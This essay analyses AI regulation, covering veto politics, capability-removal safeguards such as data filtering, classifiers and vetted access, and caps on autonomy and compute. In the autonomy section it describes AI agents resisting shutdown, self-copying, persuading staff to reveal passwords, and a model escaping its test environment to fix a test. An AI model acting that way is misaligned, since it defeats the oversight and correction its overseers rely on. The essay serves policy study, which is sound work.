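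Trump could veto a law limiting AI. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. By Hashim's numbers, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. The industry can therefore lose an election, a committee vote and the votes in both houses of Congress and still block a law by persuading Trump. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat could make Trump more willing to sign, but this is a guess, and Trump has repeatedly sided with the industry on the pace of development.

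On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use that role to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British law.

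The proposed compact resembles the 1985 Vienna Convention more than the Montreal Protocol, because it contains shared principles but no production limits and no penalty for staying out. It could still be useful. The countries that signed in Vienna agreed to binding cuts two and a half years later, after alarming new evidence emerged and the largest producer changed its position.

### Why would a company ask for regulation?

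Anthropic's support for Public First seems to contradict the theory that an industry resists limits. Even while two of its own models were unavailable, the company said government should be able to "block unsafe deployments as part of a statutory process" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). A statute would give the company notice, published criteria and a chance to appeal, none of which it could count on in June.

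A company may also want rules because it thinks its product is dangerous but can't slow down alone without falling behind. Amodei makes this kind of argument for slowing the whole industry, and DuPont reasoned similarly in 1986, though it had a profitable substitute. Regulation can also favor large developers, which can pay for lawyers and safety tests more easily than start-ups can. Leading the Future makes this complaint when it argues that regulation protects established companies. A limit on the pace of development would make it harder for others to overtake the leading company.

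The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because it removed their legal competitors. A rule backed for mixed motives can still be good, but those motives affect which rules a company will support. Amodei, for example, supports speed limits but not a pause. OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign for a single light national law, which would also spare developers the stricter state laws.

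The industry's division makes modest regulation more likely, because legislators who support it can expect help from one rich company when another attacks them. It does much less to help a pause or a lasting capability cap. Public First wants binding rules, and the populist groups care most about who controls AI, so neither of the camps that outspent Leading the Future campaigned mainly for a halt to training.

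## Can dangerous knowledge and skills be removed from a model that still sells?

AI companies have less reason to fight a restriction that leaves most of their sales intact. How far such a restriction is possible depends on separability, the degree to which a developer can restrict a dangerous capability without losing the valuable ones. As a ratio,

separability = share of the risk removed / share of commercial value lost.

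Suppose a safeguard removes 60 percent of the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon, and reduces the model's commercial value to the developer by 2 percent. Dividing the percentage of risk removed by the percentage of value lost gives a score of 30. Withdrawing the model removes all of the risk and all of the value, so it scores 1, and a safeguard that scores less than 1 removes less risk for each percent of value lost than withdrawal does. A safeguard can also score high while leaving the danger almost unchanged. For example, one that removes 1 percent of the risk and 0.01 percent of the value scores 100.

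The relevant risk is the risk a model adds beyond the alternatives, just as a technology's value is the benefit it adds beyond them. If a criminal can get the same help from a free model, a refusal removes almost no risk. Nobody can measure the added risk directly, so researchers use proxies, such as a model's score on questions about weapons-related biology. They can measure the drawbacks of safeguards much better. These points apply only to people misusing a model, because a model that acts dangerously by itself calls for limits on its autonomy instead.

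### Filtering the training data

One approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous facts in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They listed terms common in texts on dangerous biology and searched every training document for them. About 92 percent of the documents passed because they contained too few of the terms. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest. In the milder version, a small AI model reread the suspect documents from the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back.

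The team then trained models from scratch, with and without filtering. On the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, the team found no loss. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that went into training. It occupied 80 chips for a day and a half, so if a chip rents for $4 an hour, the bill was

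80 × 36 × $4 ≈ $11,500.

The strict filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents, many of them harmless, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests could miss some of the effects. Their models were also small and much weaker than commercial ones.

Removing only parts of documents from the training data, rather than whole documents, can preserve more useful knowledge. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the tokens that dealt with an unwanted subject and kept the rest of each document. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Token filtering left their largest model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000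 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for filtering whole documents. Token filtering also did less damage to knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, which is encouraging for commercial models. But the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), so the trend would have to hold at much larger sizes.

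O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It also warns that filtering very large datasets can be expensive and prone to error.

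### Leaving viruses out of biology models

Some AI models learn from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, trained Evo 2 on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). The developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the model produced only random DNA when asked to generate such viruses.

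Evo 2's loss is hard to measure exactly without a twin model trained with the viruses included. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such twins for an older family of protein models. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change a protein and were scored by the correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements.

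From the smallest model size to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. Scores on all other proteins rose by about 0.23 for both. Filtering removed 64 percent of the improvement on viral proteins and about 1 percent of the improvement on the others, a ratio of roughly 64. The 1 percent is too small to distinguish from zero, so the true ratio could be much higher.

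That calculation counts everything about viruses as risk and everything else as value, but a vaccine maker needs the model for its work on viruses. The protection was also uneven. Maiwald and colleagues found most of the loss in one family, the retroviruses, and almost none in some others. The protection also didn't last once outsiders could modify the model, as anyone can with an open-weight model, whose files are free to download.

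### Screening requests

A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests and answers with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect them. In tests of Anthropic's first version, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But they added 23.7 percent to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

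*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs much less computing power. A very simple check of the model's internal activity runs on every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier. The system adds about 1 percent to the computing power needed and wrongly refuses 1 in 2,000 requests. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that worked on all the test questions.

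To see what this does to separability, suppose computing takes up half of a company's revenue and each wrongly refused request loses its full price. The first version would cost

0.5 × 23.7 + 0.38 ≈ 12.2 percent of revenue,

and the second

0.5 × 1 + 0.05 = 0.55 percent.

If each blocks 95 percent of attacks, the ratio rises from about 8 to about 173, so better engineering can make a restriction far cheaper within a year or so. But blocking 95 percent of attacks in a test does not remove 95 percent of the risk, because the most dangerous attackers are likely to be skilled and to keep trying.

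### Selling only to vetted customers

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted to block the dangerous uses, so it kept the model off the general market. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, could instead use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

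Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the project. Much of the benefit presumably went to people who use the repaired software without knowing about the project.

Restricted access limits which customers can use a model and leaves its capabilities intact. A vetted bank got all of Mythos Preview. Everyone outside the project, including publishers and architects with no wish to hack anything, went without its programming and reasoning as well as its hacking. For them, the restriction was close to a withdrawal, with a ratio near 1, though they could still buy Anthropic's weaker models.

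### What Fable 5's customers lost

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted organisations with its hacking safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale at $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead.

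Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that less than 5 percent of sessions are affected. The rest of the model was still worth buying. The payments company Stripe said Fable 5 finished a change to a 50-million-line program in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months.

A diverted request still gets an answer, so the loss is

share of sessions affected × share of their value lost.

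If the weaker model's answers are worth 70 percent as much, the loss is 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5 percent. Even if they are worthless, the loss is 5 percent. These figures could be too low. A biologist who knows that Fable 5 will not help may never open a session, and an hour of drug design may be worth much more than an hour of homework. But Anthropic was short of computing power at launch and planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks, so it might not have been able to sell much more anyway.

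The safeguards annoyed security professionals. In SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, a researcher at IBM says the model rejected innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post, and another specialist says that even "write secure code" set off the safeguards. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), an Anthropic manager had conceded at the launch that some harmless requests would be blocked at first.

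Anthropic then tightened the safeguards before loosening them. After the government-forced withdrawal in June, it added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In August it narrowed the biology safeguards, which reduced diversions to the weaker model by about 85 percent. It allowed a later version, Fable 5.1, to look for flaws in software, and users of its programming tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the hacking safeguards.

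| What ordinary customers went without | For how long |
|---|---|
| Any model of the Mythos class | 7 April to 9 June, nine weeks |
| Fable 5's help with almost all biology | 9 June to 7 August, more than eight weeks |
| Fable 5's help in finding software flaws | From 9 June until Fable 5.1 |
| Help with professional biology and drug development | Still restricted in Fable 5.1 |
| Help in writing code that exploits flaws | Still restricted in Fable 5.1 |

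Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad block on biology at launch. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, for programmers and accountants as well as biologists. That seems clearly right commercially, since blocking too much of one subject for two months loses far less revenue than selling nothing.

Comparing the same model with and without safeguards shows more directly how much they reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent without the safeguards and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent with them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The safeguards therefore lowered the score by about 8 percent, even with a weaker model completing the tasks they interrupted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 37.3 percent, so the safeguards would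 probably not deter a customer choosing between it and Fable 5.1.

Besides accepting refusals, businesses had to let Anthropic keep their traffic with Fable 5 for 30 days so that it could detect attacks. Customers complained, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic let eligible customers avoid this requirement.

Some of the restrictions also protect Anthropic's business. Blocking distillation makes it harder for rivals to copy its models. Under another safeguard, which Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic describing, Anthropic makes Fable 5 less effective for users who are developing competing models, without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. If a company adopts restrictions that protect its business, that is weak evidence that it would accept ones that only cost it money.

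### Why is hacking harder to separate than biology?

Weapons-related biology accounts for very little of what customers pay for. When Fable 5 diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, along with those about hacking and distillation, these diversions together affected fewer than one session in twenty. The dangerous facts also appear in only a small share of training documents, so developers can filter those documents out.

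Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning, which many customers pay for. A security flaw is a mistake in a program, so a model that is good at finding mistakes will find security flaws too. Removing every text about hacking from the training data would probably leave much of the skill intact. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether such filtering can limit abilities as intertwined as offensive hacking and cyber defence.

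That leaves screening and vetting, which have to judge purpose. A programmer checking her own code and a thief studying someone else's may send much the same request. Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to find flaws but not to write code that exploits them. This made the model more useful to defenders, but attackers also need to find flaws. Interruptions fell, probably partly because Anthropic accepted more risk, so its ability to separate dangerous uses from legitimate ones may have improved less than the fall suggests.

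Dangerous knowledge in biology is also harder to separate from useful knowledge than it first looks. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. And the best models no longer depend entirely on specialised data. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 beat sophisticated programs built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained it for this task. If general reasoning can replace specialised training, filtering will remove less of the danger, and the problem in biology will become more like the one in hacking.

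Society may also lose more from the biology restrictions than Anthropic does. The company says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its drug design work about tenfold, and it considers biology and medicine the area where AI could do the most good. In Jones's calculations, longer lives justified taking much more risk than higher consumption did. A rule that reduces revenue by 1 or 2 percent could therefore hold back a much larger share of AI's benefits.

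Vetting can recover some of this. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved scientists use Mythos 5.1 for professional research, and in October the company opened a three-tier programme for security teams. But at release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations. A small laboratory in Brazil with an equally good use for the model might have much less chance of getting it.

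### How long does a restriction work?

All these safeguards are imperfect, and a company's safeguards apply only to its own models. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Some of what Fable 5's safeguards block is already available elsewhere. In June, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that had prompted the government to act against Fable 5. Blocking requests to find such flaws makes the model less useful to customers and reduces risk very little.

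A delay of several months can still help a lot if people use it well. The Glasswing partners could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model, and attackers can't use a repaired flaw, however good their model is. Protection against a new disease takes longer, because someone has to develop and distribute vaccines and treatments. Restricted access therefore protects people more from hacking than from new diseases, even though hacking skills are harder to separate from the skills customers want.

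For biology, it matters more that open-weight developers filter their data too. The computing needed for filtering would be no obstacle if it stayed below 1 percent of the computing used for training, as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. But a developer that gives its model away earns nothing extra by making it worse at virology, and one developer's filter does not stop another from releasing an unfiltered model.

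## Can autonomy and generality be capped without losing most of AI's value?

A developer can delete papers on dangerous viruses from a model's training data. There is no comparable set of documents for loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. The abilities a system would need to escape control are mostly ones that customers pay for. An agent that can plan a week of office work could also plan how to avoid a shutdown. One that writes good software could copy itself to other computers, and one that writes persuasive sales letters could talk an employee into revealing a password.

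A system trained to reach goals may resist shutdown even though nobody asked it to. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gains resources. They think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals that it pursues, and the means to act on the world, and that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. If they are right, a limit does not have to remove every skill that a rogue system could use.

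### Forbidding a combination

The proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is based on a similar idea. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. Systems with only one of these properties would face few limits. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person but does nothing else. Systems with two of the properties would be legal but need much closer oversight. For instance, a highly intelligent general model could answer questions as long as people made the important decisions.

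Aguirre would enforce this by capping the computing power used to train a model and to run it. Developers of systems with all three properties would also have to pay for any harm those systems caused, even if nobody had been careless. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt from this rule. Because he would cap running as well as training, his plan could restrict some products that a pause would not affect.

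The chapter *Engineering the future* predicts that society "may lose surprisingly little" by capping AI's autonomy and generality. It argues that people have barely begun to use current systems, and that many of the AI systems that outperform humans are narrow. Scientists with better tools could make many of the discoveries that others expect from autonomous AI. The chapter acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer and treats this as a real drawback, but people could still build more autonomous systems later if they learned how to do so safely.

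Whether he is right depends on how the three properties combine to produce value. Suppose we score each from 0 to 1 and treat the danger as their product, so that it disappears if any of them does. For a system that scores 1 on all three, cutting autonomy to 0.2 removes 80 percent of the danger. If the system's value is the average of the three scores, it falls only to

(0.2 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 73 percent.

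But value may also be multiplicative, because customers want a system that can do a whole job by itself. In that case, value falls to 20 percent, and the cap removes as much value as danger. Aguirre's prediction fits the first assumption better. Sytsma's simulations for RAND are closer to the second, since the economy in them grew nearly three times as fast with agents as with tools.

### An AI that only predicts

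The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that has no goals and little ability to act. His "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would estimate the probability that a statement is true by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data.

Suppose two theories about a new drug explain the evidence equally well. One implies a 20 percent chance of serious harm and the other implies none. The system would report

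0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percent.

A model trained in the usual way might settle on the second theory and report that the drug was safe. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to help researchers form hypotheses and design experiments. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the harm from an agent's proposed action and blocking it if the risk was too high. They would also allow some narrow agents, such as self-driving cars and laboratory robots, if those agents' limited abilities kept the risk low enough.

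In July 2026 Bengio's team published a mathematical case for the design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals, because it never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to understate the danger in many answers in a coordinated way. If that took five false answers, and each had a 1 in 100 chance of arising by accident, the chance of all five would be

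0.01^5 = 1 in 10 billion.

This illustration assumes that the errors are independent, but a single gap in the data could cause all five. The argument does not cover such honest mistakes, or people who misuse the predictor. The design is also incomplete, because it needs a step that converts ordinary text into records of who claimed what, so that the system does not treat a claim as a fact. The team has specified what this step must do but has not provided a finished method. Nobody yet knows how much customers would pay for such a system.

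It would also be easy to turn a good predictor into an agent. A user could ask what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could do this automatically, so a limit on agency has to cover the software around a model as well as the model itself. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's organisation LawZero, describes extending the predictor to agents as part of LawZero's current research. This suggests that even the main advocates of non-agentic AI do not expect predictions to be enough for every purpose.

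### Stopping general models from improving

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a much stricter limit. The institute considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

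| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would have banned new models trained with that much compute. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

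Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips running at half their top speed do about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second. They would need

10^24 / (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 127 million seconds,

or four years, to reach the banned level. They would pass the level that needs approval in about two weeks, so the chip limit is much better at preventing very large runs than medium-sized ones.

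A limit on computing power alone would not cap AI capabilities for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a training run within the limit could produce a model that would once have needed 243 times as much computing. They therefore want to ban research that would make general models more capable, although they consider restrictions on research a bad idea in most fields.

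The treaty would preserve most of AI's current economic value but give up most of what better general models would add, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would forgo useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Their plan also depends on acting early. If developers had already trained a model that could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, there may be little time left to act.

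### Do agents always beat tools?

The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that tools can compete. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern starts from a rule in computing called Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If people's work takes up a share h of the time, and AI does the rest s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

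If people account for half the time a process takes and AI makes the other half ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could at most double its speed. An agent that did the whole job ten times as fast would finish much sooner.

People may also stop contributing much to the work. In "advanced chess", where each player has a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including slips with the mouse, increasingly decided games. A person who approves an AI system's decisions without being able to judge them slows the work and adds little safety.

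Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A system that can choose what data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem can learn more efficiently than one that takes whatever people give it. An agent could also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

That last point is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is. Today's models get much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which requires no autonomy. A tool might therefore explain a disease nearly as well as an agent but be much worse at running a laboratory overnight.

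Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize apply the economic argument to nearly every job. They call tools versus agents a ["false choice"] because agents will provide value that tools cannot. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They accept that AI will mostly assist people in the short run, but expect full automation to outcompete such assistance eventually.

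Some people who fear AI also doubt, for a different reason, that developers can choose to build tools instead of agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. The page's example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. If this is generally true, a company could sell a model as a tool and still have trained something riskier. Bengio proposes a different training method, but nobody has yet shown that it can produce models that match today's best.

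Drago replies that people can make tools more competitive before agents take over. He expects workers who fear for their jobs to pay for AI that keeps them useful, and they outnumber the companies trying to automate their work. With more customers, tool makers should learn faster and cut their costs. He also hopes for narrow systems that surpass general ones in their own fields, as AlphaFold did in predicting protein shapes. He wants investment to begin soon, since people who have lost their jobs will have less to spend. Like Mechanize, he has a commercial interest in his position, because his company makes AI for individual users.

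His claim in 2025 that tools were more useful than agents now looks wrong, at least for programming, where agents do long tasks and sell well. He admitted that he could not guarantee his approach would work. But tools would not have to outcompete agents in an open market if governments capped autonomy for everyone. Gwern's argument shows why companies would drop tools if they were free to, and a binding law would remove that freedom. The same argument implies that companies and countries would be tempted to break the law, since secretly using agents might give them a large advantage.

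### Where does the money come from?

Coding is the clearest example of customers paying for autonomy. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code, its programming agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, over twice as much as at the start of January. The company's total was then $14 billion a year, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, so Claude Code's share was about

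2.5 / 14 ≈ 18 percent.

At the end of 2025, Claude Code brought in at most roughly $1.25 billion of the $9 billion total, or about 14 percent. The product was therefore growing faster than the rest of the company. Its share understates how much Anthropic earns from coding, because programmers also use Claude through other products.

Users who do not program pay much less. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic earns on average under $75 a month, or less than $900 a year, from each such user on its plan for large organisations. That is small compared with an office worker's salary, so either these people use AI lightly or competition keeps the price far below what it is worth to them.

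OpenAI's figures are less specific. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that business customers provided more than half of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and credits coding agents among other products. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's enterprise business doubled in the same quarter. If both figures describe the same sales, business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion while total revenue rose from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion. Businesses would then account for about three quarters of the growth, though they buy chatbots as well as agents.

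A cap on autonomy would not destroy all the revenue from agents. A programmer could still use a coding system that stopped for approval every few minutes, though it would be worth less. Suppose agents bring in 40 percent of a developer's revenue, and the supervised version is worth half as much. The developer would lose

0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent.

That is a serious loss, but well under half of its business. If agents grew to 80 percent of revenue, the same cap would cost 40 percent of revenue. Supervision would probably also remove more of the agents' value as they became able to work alone for longer. Aguirre's prediction that society would lose little is therefore more plausible for a cap imposed soon than for one imposed after companies have reorganised around agents.

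### Would it be cheap to ban AI that automates AI research?

A narrower cap might target the ability to do AI research without human help, which worries many researchers most. If AI systems had this ability, each generation could help build a better one, and capabilities might grow faster than people could test them. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before that point.

An argument by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two of the founders of Mechanize, seems to imply that such a ban would give up little of AI's economic value. In 2025 they argued that most of this value will come from automating work across the whole economy, and much less from automating research. The relative size of the two markets supports their claim. The United States spends about 3.5 percent of its GDP on research and development of every kind, while roughly half goes to employees' pay. Research is worth more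 to society than it costs, but AI research is only a small part of total research spending.

But AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and working out why they failed. An agent that can repair a bank's payment software has many of the skills needed to repair the software that trains a model. The table uses invented numbers to show how this overlap changes the value lost to a ban. The risk ratings run from 0 to 10, and the last column assumes that a developer can remove the ability to do AI research only by weakening related skills.

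| Capability | Share of revenue | Risk rating | Share of the capability lost if skills overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions and drafting text | 40% | 1 | 0% |
| Ordinary coding | 30% | 3 | 60% |
| Other long tasks done alone | 25% | 6 | 20% |
| Automating AI research | 5% | 10 | 100% |

If AI research were fully separable, the cap would cost 5 percent of revenue and remove 10 of the 20 risk points. It would remove 50 percent of the risk for 5 percent of the value, a separability ratio of 10. With the overlap, the cost is

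0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 25 + 5 = 28 percent of revenue.

The cap now removes 13 points, or 65 percent of the risk, because the weaker coding and planning skills are also less dangerous. But the ratio falls to 65/28 ≈ 2.3. Adding up risk ratings is crude, since the danger comes from combinations of skills, but overlap would make the ban sacrifice more of AI's value under any measure of risk.

Revenue also leaves out the value of automated research to developers, who can use it to build their next models without selling it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share-sale documents as saying that automated research is its core business plan and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A ban covering every developer would remove the fear of falling behind, but it would still slow the arrival of better models. This makes Erdil and Barnett's argument less reassuring,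 because the broad automation they expect requires more capable AI, and automated research may be the quickest way to get it.

Governments could instead ban the use of AI for this research and leave the skill in place. Banks could keep their coding agents, while inspectors checked a handful of frontier developers. If such a ban prevented two thirds of the automated research in the table, it would remove about 33 percent of the risk and 5 percent of the revenue, a ratio of nearly 7. That is much better than weakening every coding model. But the ban would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to distinguish research on a new training method from routine work on the same software. Scher and colleagues rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to expose forbidden research, but fewer people will know enough to report it as agents do more of the work.
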